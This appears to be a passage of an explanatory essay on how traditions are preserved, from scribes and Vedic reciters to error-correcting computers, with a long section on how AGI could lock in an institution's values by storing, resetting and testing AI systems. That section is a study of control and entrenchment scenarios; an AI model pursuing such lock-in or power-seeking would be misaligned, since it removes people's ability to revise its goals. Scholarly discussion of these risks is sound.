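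In medieval manuscripts, for example, many errors began as scribes' attempts to restore the correct spelling or the original meaning. Scribes must often have used the same knowledge to repair an earlier copyist's slip successfully. Suppose an abbot had forbidden his scribes to correct anything. The texts should have become more stable if individual judgment only introduced changes. But if it also repaired them, slips would have accumulated, and the texts might have ended up further from the originals.

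*Culture without copying or selection* also distinguishes convergent transformation from guided variation. Researchers generally use guided variation for learning that makes a trait more useful, but convergent transformation can change a trait in any direction. For example, when Hawaiian speakers adopt English words, they turn both "b" and "f" into "p", which fits the sounds of their language without improving the words. However, some definitions of guided variation don't require the trait to become more useful, and under those definitions little of the distinction remains.

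Acerbi and Mesoudi are largely right for predicting how common a trait will become, because the same equations describe both processes. Morin's point matters for predicting what happens when the learners or their methods change, as with the abbot's rule. A model that treats preserving and changing as separate abilities would suggest that one can remove the ability to change traits without affecting the ability to preserve them.

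### Deciding case by case

The two schools now agree on more than their arguments suggest. Henrich and Boyd think it plausible that people learn inaccurately and transform what they learn in many domains. They deny only that this makes selection unimportant. Morin accepts that faithful transmission occurs and can lead to something much like natural selection. Both sides hold that a tradition can be stable without accurate copying by individuals. Morin, like Acerbi and Mesoudi, thinks researchers have to estimate the balance for each tradition. He suspects that the schools have different impressions partly because his own has concentrated on religion, knowledge and oral traditions, and the other on technology and institutions.

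The answer can also depend on what researchers count as the trait. If a woman knows three stories and her son learns two of them word for word, counting each story as a trait makes this look like selection, because two stories have survived unchanged and one has not. But if the trait is her whole repertoire, he has transformed it. Researchers studying portraits face the same choice, since they can follow either the paintings or the painters.

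Few studies have compared selection and attraction directly. Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of one experiment that did, by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas, on stories with more and less disgusting content. In one version, people retold the stories from memory along a chain, and the disgusting parts survived better. In another, people could not alter a story but chose whether to read it and pass it on, and they also favoured disgusting content. The less disgusting material vanished when people could only choose, but some of it remained when they could only retell. Acerbi and Mesoudi take this as a sign that selection had the larger effect. The comparison is rough, because rejecting a story removes all of it at once, while someone retelling it may forget only parts.

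Prehistoric arrowheads suggest that the balance can differ even for the same kind of object. Arrowheads from Nevada came in a few uniform types, while those from California varied widely. The archaeologists Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens proposed that hunters in Nevada copied the designs of successful or prestigious hunters, while those in California adjusted their own by trial and error. Mesoudi and a colleague later reproduced both patterns in the laboratory, though only under certain conditions. Here individual adjustment increased variety instead of producing a single form, which can happen when people find different good solutions to the same problem.

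In other cases the two processes probably explain different features of one tradition. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that the undead are popular because they are mostly like people but break one or two expectations in striking ways, which makes them easy to remember and reinvent. That doesn't explain why Dracula is so much better known than other vampires, which they suggest is due to selection among many characters who were about equally memorable.

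## What stays the same when a text is copied exactly

An accurate reprint of *Dracula* has the words that Bram Stoker published in 1897, but today's readers may understand them differently from the first readers. A text's wording, its *reading* (what people take the words to mean) and the conduct it guides do not always persist together. A woman who copies her great-grandmother's recipe exactly may bake a different cake because her cup is larger. Her cousin may have lost the recipe but still bake the original cake because he learned by watching.

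People also acquire wording and interpretations in different ways. A child imitates the sound of "dog" but has to infer its meaning. Similarly, someone who learns a text by rote preserves its wording but still has to work out what it means, although Claidière and colleagues regard rote learning as a rare case in which people only preserve what they receive.

### Hebrew scribes

The Great Isaiah Scroll, found at Qumran in 1947, is the oldest known copy of the Book of Isaiah. It dates from about 125–100 BCE and contains all 66 chapters. Scholars can compare it with the Masoretic Text, the standard Hebrew version, which survives in manuscripts about a thousand years younger.

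Goncalves (1992), in *The Isaiah Scroll*, describes the consonants of the two texts as basically identical, apart from a few hundred variants. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Insertions in the Great Isaiah Scroll* reports that the critical edition lists more than 2,600 variants over 75 pages. Many of these are minor. The two counts presumably differ because scholars disagree about what counts as a variant, so even for texts, fidelity depends on the level of detail at which they are compared.

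The scroll can't be the ancestor of the medieval text, because its copyist deliberately updated the Hebrew to that of the late second century BCE, whereas the medieval manuscripts preserve an older form. Other scribes must therefore have copied more conservatively, and a second Isaiah scroll from Qumran is much closer to the medieval text. The comparison shows that Hebrew scribes could preserve a long text very well for a thousand years, but it doesn't give an error rate per copy. The Text & Canon Institute also warns against drawing conclusions about the whole Old Testament from one copy of one book.

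The copyist who updated the Hebrew wrote what seemed to be the proper form, like the student who silently corrects a lecturer's misspelling. But the older forms the copyist replaced had been correct.

*Yet Before the Sins of Reading Could Be Committed* (2025) describes a similar problem in India, where the climate forced people to keep recopying their manuscripts. A scribe who found something unflattering could easily blame an earlier copyist and change it. Scribes also revised texts to suit the religious and aesthetic conventions of their own time.

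Sometimes a reader's interpretation became part of the text. The Biblical Archaeology Society points to seven passages in the medieval text of Isaiah that the scroll originally lacked, and attributes them to learned scribes who added complete thoughts of their own while copying. The scroll's copyist, who was rather careless, may instead have left some of them out. But if they are additions, later scribes who copied them perfectly preserved an earlier reader's interpretation as if it were Isaiah's.

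### Reciting the Rigveda

The Rigveda is the oldest of the Vedas, the sacred Sanskrit collections of ancient India. Poets composed its 1,028 hymns around 1500 BCE, give or take a few centuries. Brahmins, members of the priestly caste, have passed them on from memory ever since. Staal (1986) explains in *The Fidelity of Oral Tradition and the Origins of Science* how they avoid losing words.

The sounds of Sanskrit words change when the words are spoken together, somewhat as "a" becomes "an" before "apple". For example, *ehi* ("come") and *atra* ("here") combine into *ehyatra*. Reciters therefore learn the hymns both with the words run together and with the words separated. They also learn patterns that repeat the words in a fixed order. In this table, each number stands for a word, and the last column shows how many times a reciter says a word from the middle of a passage.

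| Pattern | Order of the words | Times each word comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 1 |
| Pairs | 12 / 23 / 34 | 2 |
| Pairs, forward and back | 122112 / 233223 / 344334 | 6 |
| Pairs and triplets, forward and back | 1221123321123 / 2332234432234 | 13 |

If a reciter drops a word from the continuous version, the pattern doesn't reveal the mistake. But if he recites the words in overlapping pairs (12, 23, 34) and forgets 23, he will jump from 12 to 34, and the break will show that something is missing. Reversing the pairs puts different sounds next to each other, so he also has to know how adjacent words combine in either order.

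The training is severe. Bronkhorst's *Literacy and Rationality in Ancient India* (2002) quotes an account in which the teacher recites a quarter of a verse and the pupil repeats it three times. They do this twelve times, then do the same with half verses and whole verses, for a total of 108 repetitions. According to Staal, pupils should begin at about seven and need at least five years to learn the Rigveda with the patterns.

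Staal reports that the Rigveda has no variant readings, that other ancient works always quote it in the same form, and that the oral versions of the Vedas differ less than the manuscripts do. The Sanskrit scholar Michael Witzel has compared the recitation to a tape recording. *Frits Staal on the sameness of Vedic recitation* (Allen, 2024) quotes him as adding that reciters have even preserved a musical accent that speakers lost long ago.

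### How exact was it?

The anthropologist Jack Goody, who had recorded recitations of a long myth in northern Ghana, and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that oral transmission can never be as faithful as writing. According to Schiffman, Goody did not believe that anyone could have transmitted the Vedas without writing. Staal accepts that Goody's view fits the Indian epics, whose bards learned a summary and some finished verses and filled in the rest to please their listeners. But he regards the Rigveda as an important exception, and Schiffman agrees. In *Digital Guru*, Gerety calls the Vedas the main counterexample that specialists on India have raised against theories like Goody's.

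The dates support Staal's view. The earliest Indian inscriptions in a known script are from the third century BCE. Houben (2011), in *Vedic ritual as medium in ancient and pre-colonial South Asia*, notes that the oldest dated Rigveda manuscript in a major Indian collection is from 1464 CE. In the eleventh century the traveller al-Biruni reported that brahmins did not allow anyone to write the Vedas down, but that a Kashmiri brahmin had recently done so because he feared people would forget them.

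Some people probably broke the rule earlier, since the epic Mahabharata condemns those who write down the Vedas to hell, and there would be little reason to threaten them if nobody did it. Al-Biruni also heard that the brahmins had forgotten and lost the Veda several times. If that is true, they must have recovered it, perhaps from other reciters.

The early centuries are the most uncertain. Staal dates the first word-by-word versions to about 1000 BCE, but Houben thinks brahmins developed the Rigveda's word-by-word version around 500 BCE, when they encountered the writing systems of the Persian Empire. On Houben's dating, people had already been passing on the collected hymns for about 700 years without this safeguard. We can't learn what happened in those centuries from the agreement among today's reciters, because it shows only that they have all preserved the same earlier version.

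The language of the hymns is better evidence about that period. It closely matches the early stage of the language that linguists reconstructed by comparing Sanskrit with related languages, and the reciters had no way of knowing that reconstruction. If they had been changing the hymns to fit their own speech, as the Isaiah copyist did, much of this old grammar would have disappeared. Reciters could still have lost or replaced some words early on without leaving a trace.

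### Words without their meaning

The recitation patterns protect only the form of the hymns. Staal writes that no corresponding tradition preserves their meaning, which Indian scholars debated for centuries. One ancient ritualist, Kautsa, held that the verses priests recited in rituals had no meaning. Al-Biruni reported that brahmins recited the Veda without understanding it, and that only a few learned its explanation. According to Bronkhorst, some people think that understanding the Vedas makes them harder to memorise. Heyes suggested something similar about her Latin grace.

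Staal follows one verse through its history. In the hymn, the poet asks Agni, the god of fire, to come quickly to his own group's offering and leave the chants of their rivals. The poet may have made a rude gesture as he mentioned the rivals. Later priests recited the same verse before dawn as one of 360 in a litany, where the rivalry no longer mattered. The words stayed the same, but people understood and used them differently.

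Knowing the words did not preserve how they were used in rituals either. Priests began to forget which verses to recite at which point, although reciters still knew every verse in its original order. The priests then wrote manuals that listed the verses in ritual order but gave only the opening words of each, since they could rely on the reciters for the rest.

A ritual can also outlast the beliefs that once went with it. The practice of making offerings into a fire spread with Buddhism from India to Central and East Asia, among people with a different religion and unrelated languages. These people adapted the sounds of the Sanskrit formulas to their own speech but did not translate them, so the word *agni* remained even where nobody used it for an ordinary fire.

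### What readers add

Reciters can preserve words they don't understand, but most people who affirm a doctrine think they know what it means. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, tested whether people use the concept of God they profess when they follow a story. Their participants were university students of many religions and none, who answered on the assumption that God exists. In the main group, 17 of 18 agreed that God knows everything, and 17 agreed that God can do several mental tasks at once. No one who answered the question about location thought that God is in only one place at a time.

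The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy traps his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but soon pushes one of the rocks so the boy can get free. After a brief distraction, the students had to say which of 66 statements had been part of the stories. Forty-four were about ordinary facts. The other 22, none of which had been in the stories, implied that God has human limitations, for instance that God had just finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy. The students judged 86% of the ordinary statements correctly but only 39% of those about God, which is worse than guessing.

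Barrett and Keil tested whether the stories themselves caused the errors. They told another group about an imaginary computer that is everywhere, reads minds and does many things at once, and used it in place of God in the stories. Accuracy on the corresponding statements rose to 49%, and it was 47% in a group that heard the stories about God but first answered questions about God's powers. So the idea of God that people had in mind made some difference, but both groups still made many errors.

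Poor memory doesn't explain the errors, because other students made them too, with the printed stories in front of them and no time limit. The table shows their accuracy on statements about God, or the character who replaced God, divided by their accuracy on ordinary statements.

| Character in the stories | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, after an instruction to think of God as radically different from a human | 55.9% |
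| God | 62.2% |
| God, after a survey about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings with similar powers, whose descriptions the students could consult | 92.5% |

The differences among the first three rows were not statistically significant. These results are the most relevant to exact copying, because the students had every word of the text and still thought it contained things it did not.

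Thirteen more students rewrote four of the stories in their own words. Of their 52 versions, 26 added something that made God more humanlike, such as "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds", and only two added something that made God less so. If other people had learned the stories from these versions, God would probably have become more humanlike with each retelling.

The experiments were small, and nobody asked the students to learn a creed. Many of the students were atheists or agnostics, but Barrett and Keil saw no obvious difference between them and the believers. People who have recited a doctrine every week since childhood might apply it more consistently.

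### Did the stories suggest it?

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argues that the wording led students to attribute a human limitation to God. The story about the boy says that "though" God was answering a prayer in another part of the world, God responded "before long". The word "though" makes sense there only if being busy elsewhere would normally cause a delay. On this view, the students inferred the limitation because they understood English well and worked out what the writer seemed to mean.

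Westh also doubts the popular explanation that people fall back on a simple, humanlike God when they have to think quickly. The students who could read at their own pace did significantly better only when the researchers also reminded them of the character's special powers. Stories are also generally easier to follow than abstract theology. Westh thinks storytelling itself encourages people to imagine gods as persons. The Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania, for example, portray their god EnkAi as fully human in myths but identify him with the sky or the earth in hymns.

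Barrett obtained similar results with Hindu participants in 1998, but he used the same method, so this doesn't answer Westh's objection. Westh proposed a better test, which would compare the original stories with versions that lack words such as "though". If the wording caused the errors, a more careful writer could prevent many of them, but careful wording will help less if readers already think of God as humanlike.

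Both explanations are probably partly true. Westh's fits one student's comment, in a retelling, that the story "suggests" God can't listen to more than one prayer at a time. But it doesn't easily explain why people did so much better with the invented beings, unless, as Westh argues, having the descriptions at hand overrode the cues in the stories. In either case, the readers used the words as evidence and added what they thought was missing, as Sperber and Wilson would expect.

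*Attributes of God* (2016) later reported three studies in which people were more willing to attribute human psychological properties to God than human bodily ones, so they don't simply imagine a human being. Barlev et al. (2019) discuss one explanation, that people first form ideas of such beings by adapting their ordinary concept of a person. That concept would then work as a factor of attraction. But it doesn't affect everyone equally, since individual accuracy in Barrett and Keil's experiments ranged from 27% to 91%.

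### What a fixed text can do

Exact copying still affects how people read. Suppose a rule has two possible readings, and its wording fits reading A nine times as well as reading B. Readers who initially think A is 30% likely will think it is 79% likely after studying the text. If every generation has the same text and the same initial expectations, every generation will arrive at 79%.

In one of Griffiths and Kalish's chains, by contrast, reading A would eventually fall to 30%, because each learner sees only what the previous one did. When a text is copied exactly, people can go back to the source, so they don't have to learn from the previous generation's misreadings.

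But the text can't keep readers' expectations the same. If a later generation initially thinks reading A is only 5% likely, the same words will raise that to just 32%, and most people will prefer reading B. A text that fits both readings equally well gives even less protection, because readers will keep the view they started with. For the reading to be as permanent as the words, the readers would have to stay the same too, which some people think AI could make possible.

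### Can teaching preserve the reading?

A defender of the copying account could reply that people rarely inherit only a text. Parents, teachers and commentators also pass on what it means, and they correct people who misunderstand it. Fuller quotes a description of the Indian view that a text without a teacher is only "so many useless leaves or pages".

Bronkhorst describes a school for temple priests in Tamil Nadu where pupils memorise each passage exactly and the teacher then explains it. The commentator Medhatithi held that the Veda is too difficult to understand without studying other subjects, such as etymology, grammar and logic. *Yet Before the Sins of Reading Could Be Committed* notes that he added that people can also learn their duties from the conduct of the virtuous.

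People can also write down how a text should be read. The Isaiah scroll is written mostly in consonants, so readers have to supply most of the vowels, as an English reader would to read "brd" as "bird", "bread" or "beard". According to the Interpreter Foundation's *The Great Isaiah Scroll (1QIsaA)*, the medieval text adds signs for the vowels and accents. Scribes who copied those signs also passed on an earlier decision about which words the consonants stood for.

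Barrett and Keil's results give this reply some support. People made fewer humanlike errors when the researchers had just reminded them of God's powers, and hardly any when they could consult a description of an invented being. Regular teaching might have a similar effect. Barrett and a colleague also found that Christians who use images of God in worship think of God as more humanlike than other Christians do. This suggests that religious practice shapes people's readings, although people who already imagine a humanlike God may simply be more likely to use images.

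The teaching need not be very accurate either. Morin accepts that repeated exposure to a trait, especially from several people, can make its transmission reliable even if each episode is prone to error. As with conformity, though, repetition won't help if everyone misunderstands the text in the same way.

Lessons and commentaries are also made of words, so pupils have to interpret them. Teachers can get around this by watching what pupils do. A teacher can't see whether a pupil has understood a rule about sharing meat, but she can see who gets the largest portion and object if it goes to the wrong person. After enough corrections, the pupil will probably act as the teacher would in familiar situations.

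People who have learned exactly the same words may still not have the same rule in mind. Suppose a village has memorised the words "the largest share goes to the one who killed the animal". As long as people hunt with spears, everyone agrees who that is, and teachers have nothing to correct. Then somebody starts using traps. Some villagers think the share belongs to the woman who set the trap, and others think it belongs to the man who found the animal alive and finished it off. They have all learned the same sentence and followed it in the same way for generations, so neither the wording nor their past conduct can settle the matter. They will probably decide by what now seems fair.

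## How AI goals could be copied without error

The villagers who disagree about the trap can't ask the founders who made their rule, because the founders died long before anyone hunted that way. If the founders had left working copies of their own minds, the villagers could describe the trap to them and ask who should get the largest share. Some researchers think AI will make something like this possible, because a computer can copy both a text and its reader.

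### Copying the reader

What stays the same depends on what the developers of an AI system copy. If they copy only a written statement of its goals, each new system has to interpret the statement, and its interpretation will depend on how it was trained.

Developers could instead copy the system's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how an AI model responds to an input. The weights contain whatever the model has learned about its goals, as well as its tendency to read an instruction one way rather than another. Given the same software and input, a copy will respond as the original would. If the software picks among possible responses at random, the copy is as likely as the original to give each one. Developers could also copy the whole system with its memory, such as notes on past cases.

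| What developers copy | What stays the same | What can still change the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A written statement of goals | The wording | A reader with different training |
| The weights | The wording, if the model has learned it, and the disposition to interpret it | Different inputs |
| The whole system with its memory | All of this, plus what the system has learned so far | What it learns afterwards |

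Copying a model's weights passes on its goal without anyone having to put the goal into words or interpret them, as ordinary transmission requires. It also preserves the model's expectations, whereas later readers of a fixed text may bring different ones to it.

Copying also preserves mistakes. If training gives a model a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended, every copy will have the wrong goal too. Hebrew scribes may similarly have preserved an earlier reader's additions to Isaiah by copying them perfectly.

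### How a majority vote removes errors

Computers store weights as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1, and occasionally a fault or stray radiation flips one. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) calculated that if nothing corrects such errors and a memory device has the same chance of error in every cycle, its reliability declines until the memory is as likely to be wrong as right. The decline follows the same equation that Henrich and Boyd used for the folktale with two endings.

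*Digital error correction* prevents this by storing extra information that reveals which bits have changed. The simplest method is to store each bit in three places. The computer regularly compares the three copies and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the other two. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at the time of the comparison. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

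3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the probability falls to about 0.001%.

The computer has to keep making these comparisons. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping every year, these are the chances of ending up with the wrong value after a century:

| Method | Chance of a wrong value after 100 years |
|---|---|
| One copy | 43% |
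| Three copies, compared only at the end | 40% |
| Three copies, compared and repaired every year | 3% |
| Five copies, compared and repaired every year | 0.1% |

Three copies that nobody compares for a century are hardly better than one, because by then each is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Gács (1986) makes the general point that stored information decays without active maintenance.

Real memory is far more reliable than this. Suppose a bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, and a computer compares and repairs the copies daily. With three copies, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would pick up about two million wrong bits in a billion years. With five copies, it would have a 99.99% chance of having no wrong bits after that time. This assumes that someone or some machine keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware.

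Repeating every bit also takes more space than necessary. For example, engineers can protect four bits of data with three extra bits, each of which records whether a particular group of the data bits contains an odd number of 1s. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that, by a known theorem, the chance of error in long messages can be made as small as one likes with a modest increase in length.

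### When the copies fail together

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one copy doesn't make errors in the others more likely. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the copies inside it. A design flaw can also damage every copy, but less visibly. Suppose each copy still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a tenth of that comes from a flaw that affects every copy. Three copies then reduce the error rate to about 0.12%, and no number of copies can reduce it below 0.1%.

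Von Neumann studied machines in which three identical parts send their results to a voting device that can itself make errors. If the device errs less than one time in six, repeated voting keeps the error rate stable. For example, if the device fails 8% of the time, errors settle at about 10%. If it errs more than one time in six, the output eventually becomes worthless. The same threshold explains why copying the majority of three people could not preserve a folktale when learners misread one person in five.

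But a machine that ends in a single voting device can never be more reliable than that device. Von Neumann's solution was to carry every message, including the final result, on a large bundle of wires, which counts as a 1 if nearly all the wires carry a 1. At intervals, the machine passes the bundle through a "restoring unit" (Gács 1989, *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*), which suppresses the minority signal. If single components are reliable enough, a large enough bundle can make errors as rare as the designer wants.

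Similar methods protect calculations, which matters because an AI system has to use its weights as well as store them. A computer can break a calculation into parts, do each part several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the total number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion roughly doubles that number.

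### Exact copying relies on attraction

All these methods need discrete values, such as 0 and 1. The voltages inside a computer vary continuously, so its circuits have to keep them close to two standard levels.

A computer carries out each logical step with a small circuit called a gate. In *Regenerative Property*, a lecture for engineering students, Li (2025) explains why gates must restore the signals they receive. Suppose a circuit represents 1 by one volt and 0 by zero volts, and a signal loses 0.05 volts on its way from each gate to the next. If every gate passed on exactly the voltage it received, a 1 would fall to 0.5 volts after ten losses, halfway to a 0. A working gate might instead produce a full volt whenever it receives more than 0.7. The next gate would then receive 0.95 volts, so the losses would not accumulate, however long the chain.

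A circuit can't restore a noisy signal to one of two standard levels if its output is simply proportional to its input. The output has to stay nearly constant when the input is near either level and change steeply in between. According to a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, even moderate noise can push a signal in the middle range to either level.

Error-free copying therefore depends on convergent transformation, with 0 and 1 as the attractors. Each gate preserves the message by moving the voltage it receives toward the level for 0 or 1, as the student preserved the lecturer's word by correcting the misspelling. The strong attractors in Henrich and Boyd's model of farm contracts had a similar effect.

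The gates pull each voltage toward 0 or 1 regardless of what the message means, so a file that describes a plan to protect a forest is exactly as stable as one that describes a plan to clear it. Human scribes also restore symbols, for instance by writing a clean letter where they see a smudged one, but they may also "restore" the grammar or the meaning, as the Isaiah copyist did with the older Hebrew. A computer can preserve an arbitrary text for so long because the attraction operates only on single bits.

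### A stored original that judges new cases

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this reliability to argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They start with how little a text records. The people who wrote the Bible have influenced today's world more than people who lived before writing, but they didn't write down enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create.

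A stored mind could contain much more detail. The institution might use a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, and ask it what that person would think. If nobody can build one, an AI system could spend a long time learning the institution's goal and discussing borderline cases with the founders. It could also store a lot of information about the founders and use it to predict their opinions on questions they never considered.

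Digital error correction would protect the stored mind against small faults. To guard against earthquakes and fires, the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost. Suppose it had five sites, each with a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed on any day, and could rebuild a site within a day. If the disasters were independent, it would lose all five on the same day about once in 2.7 trillion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the information.

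A preserved goal has no effect unless something acts on it, so the institution would have AI systems do all the work its survival depends on. These systems would have to be *aligned* with its goal, meaning that they pursue it competently and depart from it only by mistake, not to undermine it. Today an institution has to rely on people, who have their own desires for things like status and survival.

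Nobody has solved the general problem of aligning AI, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI would need only about human-level ability. It could also be slow and expensive, because an institution that already dominated the world could prevent others from using unaligned systems. And the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. A group might accept a single, slightly inaccurate transfer of its values to an AI that would never have to pass them on again, because the alternative is many generations of people who each pass them on imperfectly.

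In unclear cases, the institution could restart the stored original and ask it to decide. The original would remember nothing that had happened since its creation, so later experience could not have changed its values. Other AI systems would need only to predict the original's decisions fairly well, want to follow them, and ask when unsure, so they would not each need to understand the goal perfectly. This would also stop parts of the institution from developing their own interpretations and coming into conflict.

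Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century* had proposed a simpler version of the idea, in which a society keeps copies of anything important and uses them to reverse any change.

Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values without error, but proposes restarting them to end lock-in. A restart would interrupt the system's control, and its old goals might no longer suit the world around it. This is compatible with using restarts to preserve a goal, because the two proposals assume different people are in charge. An institution that controls the restart can use it to return to its original goal, whereas its opponents could use the interruption to take over. Formation Research also suggests adding random errors to a system's weights, which would make the copying less faithful but would probably also make the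 system worse at everything else.

### "Perfect transmission" between generations

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more concrete version of the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant country, company or world government wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, gives it the goal of enforcing the constitution and the power to do so, and stores copies of its weights in several places. The enforcing AGIs' weights change as they keep learning, so the dominant power reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

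Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

MacAskill also describes how values could last without a stored judge. Values have changed in the past partly because children do not simply inherit their parents' views. But most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their designers will be able to choose what the systems prefer. Parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill thinks values could then persist through "perfect transmission" from one generation to the next.

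This could happen even if nobody ruled the world. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, one generation could end it just by passing its own moral views on to every later generation.

Passing values perfectly to a new generation of AI systems is harder than copying weights. A government that reloads an old system gets exactly the same weights. A new generation may have a different design and therefore different weights, so its designers can't compare files to check whether it has the same values as the old one. They have to judge this themselves, and could test the new systems in many situations to help them do so. If they misunderstand the old values, the new systems could faithfully adopt the wrong ones.

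### Changes that are not errors

Error correction ensures that a computer carries out its program correctly, but not that the program will leave a system's goals unchanged. For example, an AI system might read thousands of reports about the effects of a law, and its weights might change exactly as its learning method prescribes. If its goals change slightly as a result, no bit is wrong, so a majority vote has nothing to correct.

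Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this limit. An AGI would have to learn new facts and new ways of dealing with problems to act competently. Designers might be able to keep its goals separate from what it learns, for instance in a formula that scores possible outcomes. But humans, the only general intelligence we have, seem to store their values as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and patterns of thought. If AGI does the same, new experiences might sometimes shift its values.

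Concepts can also shift while the wording stays the same. In the village, "the one who killed the animal" was clear until people began to use traps. An AI system told to protect persons might face a similar difficulty if it later encountered brain emulations. If it changed its idea of a person because it understood the world better, somebody would have to decide whether this was value drift or a correct application of the original goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say the answer depends on the goal.

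Restarting the original avoids any drift caused by irrelevant experience, but the original still has to learn about the case. A judge from before the invention of traps would need to hear what a trap is, how people use one, and perhaps how hunting has changed since then. One accurate briefing might emphasise the weeks that the woman spent building the trap, while another might emphasise the danger to the man who approached the wounded animal. Identical copies of the judge might side with the woman after the first briefing and with the man after the second.

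Adding copies would not solve this if they all received the same briefing, because they would all be misled in the same way, so their errors would not be independent.

### How an institution might respond

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose treating a system's new judgment as suspect if it plainly contradicts values that the original stated clearly, or if the original, on hearing a fair summary of it, was confident that it broke a rule the original never wanted broken. But even good decisions can sound terrible in summary, so the original would need very strong evidence before concluding that its better-informed successor must be wrong. A judgment would also be suspect if it depended on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments.

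Their remedies are, broadly, to reset AI systems often, test them, and have systems that have changed little supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could restart many copies of the original, brief each one differently, and let them discuss their conclusions. Their errors would then be less alike, so a majority vote would be useful again. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this process would remove much of the arbitrariness in a verdict, though perhaps not all of it.

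If the copies still disagreed, a very cautious institution could choose an option that was safe but not ideal, and keep its systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement. It could also refuse to investigate new philosophical ideas, and prevent everyone else from doing so if it had the power. Even an incoherent set of values could then last, because nobody would examine it closely enough to find the problem. At the extreme, the institution could stop all technological and social change so that its judge never faced an unfamiliar case. That might eventually be fatal, because a civilisation that stopped before it could leave the Earth would still be there when the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable in a few billion years.

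Refusing to reflect may even be necessary for some kinds of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think all institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, reflection would be a factor of attraction, and only institutions that avoided it could preserve very different values.

They don't recommend halting reflection, and hope that few institutions would want to. They suggest that an institution could remain stable except for changes it endorses, such as the results of democratic votes or moral reflection. They also warn that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems could be seriously wrong if those systems have interests.

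### What is possible and what is likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be feasible if powerful people wanted it and invested enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storing information and resisting outside disruption solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift.

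Their confidence also depends on the length of time. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. Apart from a possible encounter with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

People may never build such an institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that almost nobody might want one whose goal they could not later change, and that powerful groups could find it very hard to agree on what to preserve. But values might become locked in without much effort once people stopped dying of old age, all major technologies had been invented, and aligned AI was cheap.

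They also point out that even a small annual chance of entering a permanently stable state adds up. At 0.1% a year, a society would have a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years. However, the annual chance could fall over time, for instance if people saw the danger and prevented it.

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to control the long-term future once they can. He argues that they need not secure permanent power at first. Leaders who could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. If the periods kept doubling, seventeen of them would cover more than a million years. But if each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all seventeen would succeed would be only about 42%. MacAskill himself estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be,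 mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

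## How present AI models change what they pass on

Companies already run many copies of the same AI model and train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, though nobody has built an institution like the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Most research on how models change what they pass on concerns *language models*, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer.

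Only some of this research tests exact copying, where every step uses the same weights. In the other experiments, researchers train new models or compare models with different weights, which is more like teaching a new generation.

### Text that models rewrite

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, repeated Bartlett's procedure with language models instead of people. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. A fresh instance has the same weights but no memory of the earlier steps, so all the readers in a chain were identical. The researchers used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran each combination five times.

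One text was an angry message to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the message was much shorter, but the writer still broke off relations over the same insults. After 50 rounds of "inspiration", it had become a reflection on authentic relationships, and after 50 continuations, a tribute to a dead friend.

To measure such changes, Perez and colleagues scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

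final score = I + s × initial score

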